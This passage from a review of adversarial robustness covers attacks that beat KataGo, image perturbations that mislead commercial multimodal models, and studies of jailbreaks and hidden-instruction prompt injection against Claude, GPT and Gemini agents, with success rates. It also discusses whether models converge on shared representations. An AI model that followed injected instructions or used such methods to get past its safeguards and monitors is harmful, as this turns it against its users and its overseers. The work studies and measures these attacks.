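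Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and used its strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on a public server, and also won after giving it a head start of nine stones. With that advantage, a professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. Other players have since used the strategy against several more leading programs.

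### Three defences

KataGo's developers began adversarial training in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the self-play games from positions that contained a ring, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo with only 32 visits won all 50 test games against the original adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

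Tseng and colleagues tested two new adversaries against the December 2023 network. One won 65% of games against the network with 4,096 visits, again by forming rings. The other won 91% against it with 512 visits without forming a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training, and the two adversaries' win rates fell to 3% and 0% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then adapted an earlier adversary, using less than 1% of the computation used for all of KataGo's training. This adversary formed larger rings and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network with 4,096 visits.

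For their second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary to beat it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but it often lost to the ninth adversary, which they had trained last and held back as a test.

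Two other adversaries, trained separately without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% and 91% of games when the final program had 512 visits, but only about 5% when it had 4,096. So the defence gave real protection against some new attacks, provided the program also searched enough.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate distant points directly. This should have helped if Wu's explanation were complete. The researchers trained the transformer from scratch by self-play until it was about as good as top professionals. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it, and an adapted version won 78%. On a smaller board, the researchers built a winning position for Black that contained a ring, but the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, it correctly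 gave White a 2% chance.

The table compares each defence's results against old and new adversaries. The programs had 65,536 visits against the new adversaries and far fewer against the old ones, so the comparison favours the defences.

| Defence | Old adversary's win rate | New adversary's win rate | New adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions (May 2024) | 3% | 56% | 9% |
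| Nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer's training was short and the adversary's total includes its earlier training against KataGo. Adapting the adversary to the transformer took about three-quarters as much computation as training the transformer.

None of the defences withstood a newly trained adversary, and nearly all the successful attacks used rings. Programs that had learned to resist one kind of ring often failed against another, even though people see them as the same trick. Pelrine also beat some of the defended programs, although one of the attacks took more than 20 attempts.

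Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The difficulty for the defender is finding enough different attacks to train on. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, or training a program against varied opponents rather than only copies of itself. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training had already increased the computation an attacker needed for each additional win, and thought that much more of it might make KataGo impractical to exploit. The Go results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that skill alone brings robustness, but weaker evidence against the idea that adversarial training on a larger scale could.

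### Later networks

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better than the pure transformer against the original attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and had the original adversary play 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat an ordinary convolutional network in 70% of them and the mixed network in 24%. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and every defence in the table also did well until someone trained a new adversary against it.

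Self-play is probably not the whole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspected it after the transformer failed, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore unusual positions. But both of Ju and colleagues' networks learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still easy to trap. The rarity of large rings in the training games, whether people or programs played them, fits both results better.

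KataGo itself has since adopted a transformer design. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that the new networks analyse games better and misread complicated fights less often. This improvement is in ordinary games, and is little evidence of how the networks would fare against an adversary trained to beat them.

### Whether greater skill helps

Tseng and colleagues also tested their transformer and a small convolutional network at different stages of training. The original adversary beat the networks more often as they became stronger.

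This does not prove that skill makes a program more vulnerable overall, because weaker networks may have flaws that the adversary never learned to exploit. Earlier versions of KataGo seem to have had such flaws. Wang and colleagues tried several crude strategies against KataGo playing without search. A version from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random, apparently because KataGo passed too early. No crude strategy won more than 45% of games against the 2022 version. Greater skill thus removed some obvious weaknesses but left a subtler one that took a trained adversary to find.

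### The objection from narrowness

KataGo was trained only on Go, so Shah's argument about broad training does not apply to it. A program that has seen almost no large rings gets little practice at judging them. A general system might have learned about enclosure and encirclement from many other tasks. It could also read an explanation of the trap, while KataGo can learn only from positions. KataGo's network is also tiny compared with a modern language model. On this view, the attacks show that a narrow system can be both superhuman and fragile, but not whether a general one can.

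The usual reply is that a living group is not an obscure concept. The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its writer had been certain that programs like KataGo would learn the concept robustly, since Go has few concepts and this is one of the most basic. It counts their failure to do so as "a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis".

A supporter of natural abstractions could answer that KataGo did learn the concept, in a form that works in nearly every position that arises in normal play. That would defend the hypothesis as a claim about prediction but not the argument for robustness, because an attacker looks for positions that normal play leaves out. It also doesn't easily explain why, after adversarial training on games with many rings, the programs still did not learn a rule that covered all of them. A person can usually apply the idea to new rings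 after one explanation.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that if robustness is this hard to achieve in a self-contained game, it will probably be harder in open-ended applications. That is plausible, since a chatbot's attackers have far more options than a Go player. But a more general system could also be more robust, because it has more experience from which to form sound concepts. Go programs have neither such broad experience nor so many possible attacks, so finding out which effect is larger requires tests on general models.

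## The most capable deployed models

Commercial chatbots such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are both capable and general. If broad training produces robustness, it should show in them. But outsiders cannot vary one property of these systems at a time, and a new version usually differs from the last in several ways at once:

- it is more capable;
- its developer has trained it differently on which requests to refuse;
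- separate classifiers may screen what users send and what the model replies;
- the developer may monitor accounts and ban people who keep attempting attacks.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as one underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards in Fable. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the earlier version 5, explains that classifiers flagged prompts to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. Fable 5 then either refused or handed the prompt to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A failed attack on Fable 5 may therefore be due to the model itself, the classifiers or Opus 4.8.

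Some comparisons avoid part of this problem by measuring errors that break no content policy, such as describing a picture of a dog as a street market. Refusal training and misuse classifiers should have little effect on these results.

### Altered images

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs to make models describe each one as if it were an unrelated photograph. They computed the changes using three open CLIP encoders, without querying the models they were attacking. A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how similar each attacked model's description of the altered photograph was to its description of the unrelated one. An attack counted as a success if the rating was above 0.5. The table gives success rates in per cent for three perturbation budgets.

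| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 64 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 40 | 63 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53 | 67 | 80.9 |

The rates for the two smaller budgets are all whole numbers, which suggests a smaller sample. Even so, a budget of 8/255 was enough to mislead these models about half the time.

The success rate against GPT-5.4 depends heavily on the attack. With the same budget of 16/255, AnyAttack (2025) succeeded 2.3% of the time, M-Attack (2025) 29.1%, and a 2026 version of M-Attack 46.5%.

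Nie and colleagues tested their attack on 24 models. It succeeded 88.4% of the time against Llama-Vision and 80.5% against the later Llama 4. It succeeded 88.3% of the time against Qwen3 VL and 83.2% against the later Qwen 3.5. The average success rate was 77.1% against ten leading commercial models and 81.7% against 14 other widely used models. Newer and more capable models may be slightly harder to fool, but the differences between developers are larger. The attack succeeded least often against Seed 2.0 (49.2%), which was not among the ten leading models.

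The attack also causes errors in tasks other than description. GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions about images fell from 69.6% to 21.9%, and Claude 4.6's fell from 45.2% to 7.4%. In a test of content moderation, GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of violent, sexual, shocking or illegal images before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Opus 4.8 recognised 65.7% before and 1.0% after. More reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

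*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports similar results for GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best success rates were 93% without querying the target model and 97% with a limited number of queries. The researchers kept the signal-to-noise ratio of the altered pictures above 30 decibels, so pixels typically changed by less than about 8/255.

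These results are the clearest evidence on whether general ability protects a deployed model, because safeguards against misuse mostly don't affect them. They are strong evidence that scale alone is not enough to make a model robust. However, a commercial model's language ability could have grown much faster than the quality of its image encoder, in which case the tests show the weakness of one component.

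### Harmful requests to successive versions

Safeguards matter a great deal when requests are harmful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. An open model without refusal training reworded each request to make an answer more likely. In the persuasion attack, it reworded the request once, without seeing any reply. In the search attack, it tried many versions and learned from the replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

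| Per cent | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both attacks | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Success, search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Success, persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Search, among attempts with a reply | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| Persuasion, among attempts with a reply | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell below Opus 4.8's level in Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's advantage against search came from returning nothing to 44% of attempts. When it did reply, search worked about as often as on Opus 4.8. Comparing only the attempts that got replies is imperfect, because each model replied to a different set of prompts, and Fable 5 may have answered the most innocent-looking ones.

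The models also failed on different subjects. Across both attacks, the attacker's success rate on cybersecurity requests was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. This difference may be due more to Anthropic's extra safeguards for Fable, which cover cybersecurity, than to the models' own judgment. Fable 5.1 did worst on requests about psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. If robustness came mainly from a better general understanding of harm, a newer model would probably improve on most subjects together.

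The comparison with Fable 5.1 is flawed because Franco tested it some months after the other models, using a newer attacker model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates roughly evenly, whereas the rise was concentrated in persuasion. Under search, success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. But persuasion gives the attacker only one try, so success may depend more on how well the attacker writes. If the newer attacker writes better, that could explain part of the increase, and nobody has yet run it against Fable 5.

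The ranking also depends on how many judges must rate a reply harmful for it to count as harmful. Fable 5 was the most robust at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when the threshold was one or two judges.

Familiar attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way, such as encoding it or wrapping it in a standard role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Franco thinks safety training has largely fixed these well-documented weaknesses. KataGo likewise learned to beat known adversaries, but it then lost to new ones.

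*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same collection of harmful requests but combines pictures with text. The researchers built the attacks on open models and selected 1,100 for each of five strategies. The last three strategies in the table put harmful text inside the picture. Figures are success rates in per cent, and the last row is the simple average.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 26B |
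|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 15.9 | 49.1 | 7.9 | 43.6 | 38.7 | 38.4 | 22.0 |
| IDEATOR | 30.5 | 37.8 | 8.8 | 32.6 | 26.1 | 52.6 | 27.4 |
| MML | 76.0 | 84.6 | 56.2 | 2.8 | 14.6 | 43.4 | 96.1 |
| FC-Attack | 61.0 | 71.4 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 37.0 | 18.9 |
| CS-DJ | 78.8 | 83.2 | 77.8 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 51.4 |
| Average | 52.4 | 65.2 | 44.3 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 47.5 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on all five strategies. The three versions of Opus had almost the same average, but between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MML's success rate fell from 56% to 3% and BAP's rose from 8% to 44%. A change in training or filtering that happened to affect the two strategies differently seems a more likely cause than growing capability, which would not obviously help against one strategy and hurt against another.

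Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, had the lowest average in the table, although MML almost always worked on it. Gallivanone and colleagues did not use Gemma to develop any of the attacks, so it was tested under the same conditions as the commercial models.

The scores come from a single automated judge. An empty reply also counts as a failed attack, which favours the Opus models because they return far more empty replies than the GPT models. Gallivanone and colleagues add that recent models often mix harmful details into otherwise careful answers. A model that gives longer answers can therefore score worse even when its answers are mostly careful, which may partly explain GPT-5.5's results.

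### Public contests against AI agents

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by sending emails or running code. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan AI held with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. The agents ran on 22 models from leading developers. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every job. Instructions hidden in data the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for requests typed directly into the chat.

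The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. With ten attempts per job, most models broke their rules in nearly all the jobs. More capable models, as measured by GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, tended to be somewhat less vulnerable. But there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini differed greatly in robustness despite having similar capability. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness.

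In data from this contest, differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

A later contest had nearly the same result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Participants hid instructions in material the agent would read, and usually also had to keep its final reply from revealing what it had done. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had a correlation of −0.31 with GPQA scores, which again accounted for about a tenth of the variation in success rates. Kimi K2, an open model from China, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time.

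These correlations are weak evidence in either direction. With 13 models, a measured correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.74 to 0.29. The models were also all fairly capable, and a narrow range of capability makes any relationship harder to detect. The contests do show that capability is a poor guide to which current model is more robust.

Comparing models from a single developer gives more support to the idea that capability improves robustness. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. If Anthropic gave all three similar safety training, the more capable models may have learned more from it, as Howe and colleagues suggested for the Qwen2.5 chatbots. Three models are too few to confirm this, and even if true, it would mean that scale improves robustness when combined with defences rather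 than alone.

The organisers also ran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest against a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. They worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, since some of the attacks were developed against it. But the organisers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 tasks, so at most 369 were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked again, the other attacks would still have succeeded on it 36% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resists these old attacks better, but nobody in the contest had searched for new ones against it.

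### Repeated attempts and recent system cards

Success rates for a single attempt can make a model look safer than it is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, rates were as high as 92%. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that the model consistently resists some attacks and is vulnerable mainly to others.

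Anthropic's later models have continued to get better at resisting prompt injection. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. But on prompt injection tests involving coding and computer use, it scored between Opus 4.8 and an earlier preview of Mythos, and Anthropic judged it about as vulnerable as those two models to attacks on agents. Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8, so its extra capability did not make it more robust in general.

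In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Fable 5.1, the version with extra safeguards, did worst in Franco's tests of harmful requests. The same release can thus be better at resisting hidden instructions but worse at resisting persuasive users. Prompt injections are meant to turn the model against its user, whereas jailbreaks come from the user, so training against one may not help with the other.

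### Capability or specific defences

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it has tested. The effort required has risen sharply in some cases. The institute's experts needed ten minutes and a publicly known attack to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse. Another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new attack.

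The UK AI Security Institute attributes this kind of progress to additional safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, and faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. It has not yet seen strong evidence that more capable systems are more resistant without such defences. The two systems may have come from different developers, so the comparison alone does not rule out other explanations.

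Comparing subjects within one model is more informative. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of the institute, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Differences in general capability cannot explain this thirtyfold gap, because the model was the same in both cases. Davies attributes the gap to developers' dedicated work on a small set of dangerous subjects. The subject itself could also explain part of it, since developers can block requests more freely when few people have a legitimate reason to make them.

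Comparing the same model with and without a defence also holds capability fixed. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the prompt used on its own website than without them. Conversely, anyone who downloads an open model can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any classifiers, and the model then answers harmful requests with its capability largely intact. This alters the model rather than the input, so it is not an adversarial attack, but it shows that the refusals depend on removable additions.

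Greater capability may still improve specific defences. The classifiers are trained models too, and a more capable model may apply its developer's rules to a wider range of cases. But capability can also help the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a user and a capable model may be able to converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot read. Developers who improve the main model without improving its monitor could therefore make the whole system easier to attack.

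## Whether models converge on shared representations

The hope that capable systems will become robust often rests on the idea that different learners arrive at the same concepts, which Wentworth calls natural abstractions. Researchers can test part of this idea without adversarial attacks by giving the same inputs to separately trained models and comparing their activations.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

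A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing the scene are two records of the same event. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind such records, even when they learn from different data, for different purposes or from different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence:

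- fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so more general training leaves fewer options;
- if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it;
- many complicated representations fit the same data, but training favours simple ones, and does so more strongly in larger models.

For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation would be. Suppose a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Its best solution gives observations a and b a similarity of

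log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ],

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If dogs appear in 1% of scenes, leads in 2% and both in 0.2%, they occur together ten times as often as chance would produce, and their similarity is log 10, or about 2.3. If images and text each recorded events completely, a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and text do not. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

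The formula gives a reason to doubt that convergence would bring robustness. It assigns a high similarity between dogs and any pattern that tends to occur with them, so a perfect model of the statistics of photographs would contain non-robust features. Keeping only what vision and language models share may not remove these features, even though captions do not mention faint textures. CLIP learns what images and captions have in common, and Pulfer and colleagues' attack still reduced its accuracy at choosing captions to 0.03%.

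Huh and colleagues found evidence of convergence in two comparisons. They grouped 78 vision models by how many tasks each could solve from a standard set of visual tasks. The models that solved the most tasks resembled one another closely, while the weak ones varied more. They also gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models about which items were alike. More detailed captions also increased the agreement.

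But even the best pairs scored only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a strong resemblance obscured by noise or a weak one. They also limit the hypothesis to systems trained on many tasks, since a specialised system may do better with shortcuts. KataGo plays only Go, so its failure to recognise a dead ring doesn't count against the hypothesis.

### Two measures of similarity

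Researchers compare two models by looking at which inputs each model represents as similar. They cannot compare the models neuron by neuron, because the models may have different numbers of neurons.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares overall geometry. For each model, it builds a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs, centred so that rows and columns average zero. If K and L are the two tables,

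CKA = (sum of Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ) / √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²).

A score of 1 means one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating or rescaling a model's whole set of activations does not change the score.

Huh and colleagues' figure of 0.16 is a mutual nearest neighbours score, which depends only on which inputs are closest to each other in each model. The measure finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each model, counts how many appear on both lists, divides by k and averages over all inputs. With k = 10, a score of 0.16 means that the models share an average of 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours.

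The measures can disagree. If one model stretches large distances between inputs more than small ones but preserves the order of those distances, every input keeps the same neighbours even though CKA falls.

### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated models can still have a high CKA score, and that this problem worsens as models grow. When a layer has many dimensions and the test has few inputs, two unrelated sets of activations share some patterns by chance. The CKA score expected by chance is of order d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of inputs.

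Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average when the inputs of one model are randomly reordered:

chance CKA = √(e₁ × e₂) / (n − 1),

where e₁ and e₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, which are low if most of the variation lies along a few directions. With n = 1,024, two layers with an effective dimension of 100 score 0.10 by chance, and two with an effective dimension of 400 score 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of width. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 1%, so Huh and colleagues' 0.16 is about 16 times the chance level.

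Depth also inflates scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. With more pairs, the highest score tends to be higher by chance alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues match each image with a random caption and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many such shuffles, they set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score:

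corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the score is below the threshold. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability, and afterwards 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

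Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the correction can remove a trend. The threshold for the highest score depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that produced the real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the large model appears less similar after correction. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, using the highest score over all layers.

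| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the model, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. It is therefore still unclear whether overall geometry converges. The evidence is limited because they tested only three sizes each of OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1.

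The neighbour trend is also somewhat uncertain. Huh and colleagues limit extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trend in CKA changed from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in shared neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92.

### What converges

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Back into Plato's Cave* that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. If a set of 1,024 pictures contains only two cars, both kinds of model will pick the second car as the nearest neighbour of the first, because nothing closer is available. In the much larger collections they tested, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. With 15 million items to choose from, the overlap between the models' ten nearest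 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap improved with stronger language models, but the improvement levelled off for recent ones.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the test becoming stricter as the collection grows. The ten nearest items out of 15 million are far closer to the original than the ten nearest out of 1,024. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays roughly constant. This is still consistent with vision and language models representing broad groupings more similarly than fine distinctions.

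In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues separated agreement about which items are related from agreement about how far apart they are, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They compared models' nearest neighbours and their spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect every item in a collection. They found more agreement on both among larger models, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction, and therefore argue that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links in such trees join nearest neighbours, so the trees add little evidence about larger-scale structure.

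You et al. then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if the models disagreed about its length. When a 10% difference in length removed about 60% of the weight, 39% of the agreement about neighbours and 35% about links remained. When a 1% difference removed about 60%, less than 6% of either remained. Agreement also grew less with model size as the test became stricter.

For robustness, the scale at which these studies compare inputs matters more than whether the Platonic or Aristotelian account of convergence is right. An attack with a budget of 4/255 changes an image much less than two different photographs differ from each other. The convergence studies compare only unaltered inputs, and the agreement between vision and language models already fades as the comparison becomes finer. Two models could match perfectly in which photographs they represent as similar, and a tiny perturbation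 could still change both models' answers. DINOv2-B, the main vision model in Koepke and colleagues' tests, shares structure with language models, yet Pulfer and colleagues' white-box attack on it always succeeded.

Models that represent inputs similarly may still reach different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The average similarity between their representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards, so they encoded the problems similarly but processed them differently.

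*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that similarity between models does not show what they represent. It draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light, something besides this correlation must make it a representation of dogs rather than of dogs or dimly lit horses. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. Adversarial examples raise the same puzzle. Two networks that both encode a cat image altered by an attacker as a dog would count as similar on that image, although both are wrong.

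### Shared features and shared weaknesses

If models converge on features that an attacker can reverse, they will share weaknesses as well as strengths, which is one explanation for why attacks transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks transferred best between networks that learned the same non-robust features.

In networks that store features in superposition, the link can be exact. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which covers the same small networks as Stevinson and colleagues' paper, proves that two networks have the same best attacks if their feature directions differ only by a rotation. To move an input from class j to class k, the best attack changes each feature i in proportion to

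vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ),

where v is a feature's direction. Rotating every direction together leaves these products unchanged. When the data fixed the arrangement only partly, by correlating features in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% between nearly identical arrangements.

However, attacks can transfer between models that don't share representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that always give the same answers but encode their inputs differently. An attack on the input therefore fools both. An attack on one network's internal activations usually fails on the other, because the same change points in a different direction in the other's encoding. In the paper's experiments, changes to an image could transfer between classifiers, but changes to internal activations did not. CKA would not predict this failure, since it ignores rotations.

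Measurements on ordinary networks also show that similarity and attack transfer are only loosely connected. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared many convolutional networks, whose CKA similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. For some kinds of attack, a simple statistical model predicted with over 90% accuracy how often transferred attacks would succeed, but the results varied between subsets of the data. Complex networks such as DenseNet resembled the others least, yet they were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks, when a simple link would make them less vulnerable. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) applies Huh and colleagues' neighbour measure to language models to test whether jailbreaks transfer more often between models that encode prompts similarly.

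Nie and colleagues recently used three open CLIP encoders to build an attack that transferred to commercial models. An attack that works on several encoders probably relies on something they have in common, and the commercial models seem to share it. This could indicate convergence, or the commercial models may contain image encoders trained much as CLIP was. Pulfer and colleagues targeted a single encoder with each attack and found that few attacks transferred. Models may therefore share weaknesses that attacks on a single encoder do not reveal.

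### Robust networks resemble each other

Similarity scores can also be high because features occur together in the test images. Suppose one network recognises cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the networks respond to the same pictures and get a high CKA similarity score, even though they use different features.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, deal with this by removing the features that a network does not use. They use the technique with which Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features, adjusting an unrelated picture, such as a toucan, until the network encodes it like a photograph of a cat. For the network that relies on tails, this produces a toucan with a cat's tail. The network that relies on ears does not respond to this picture, which exposes the difference between the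 two networks.

Haydn Jones's summary, *a better index of similarity*, reports that nine types of network trained on ImageNet had an average CKA similarity of 0.67 on ordinary photographs but a much lower average on the adjusted pictures. Much of the apparent convergence between ordinary image networks may therefore come from the photographs rather than the networks.

Adversarially trained networks, by contrast, became more similar to networks of every other type as they became more robust, whether or not those other networks were robust. Jones and colleagues infer that robust training leaves few workable solutions, so different designs end up with much the same representations. This resembles Huh and colleagues' argument about training on many tasks, except that the added constraint is resistance to attack. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness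 of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, independently developed essentially the same measure. They found that adversarial training also made four networks of two different designs more alike on CIFAR-10.

The overlap between robust and ordinary networks was asymmetric, possibly because ordinary networks respond to the features that robust ones use and also to many that robust ones ignore. If so, ordinary networks have the robust concepts, but their answers also depend on less reliable cues. This is the weak point in the argument from natural abstractions, which assumes that a system with the right concepts will rely on them.

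*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) later tested this idea and supports only part of it. On ImageNet, four measures showed that representations became more similar as networks became more robust. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only a neighbour-based measure showed a significant rise for ordinary images, although similarity on adjusted images rose on every dataset.

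As robustness increased, the networks' labels for ordinary images matched less often. Robust networks are usually less accurate, which may give their labels more chances to differ. But Klabunde and colleagues traced the differences to the last layer, which turns the representation into a label, and retraining that layer made the labels match more often.

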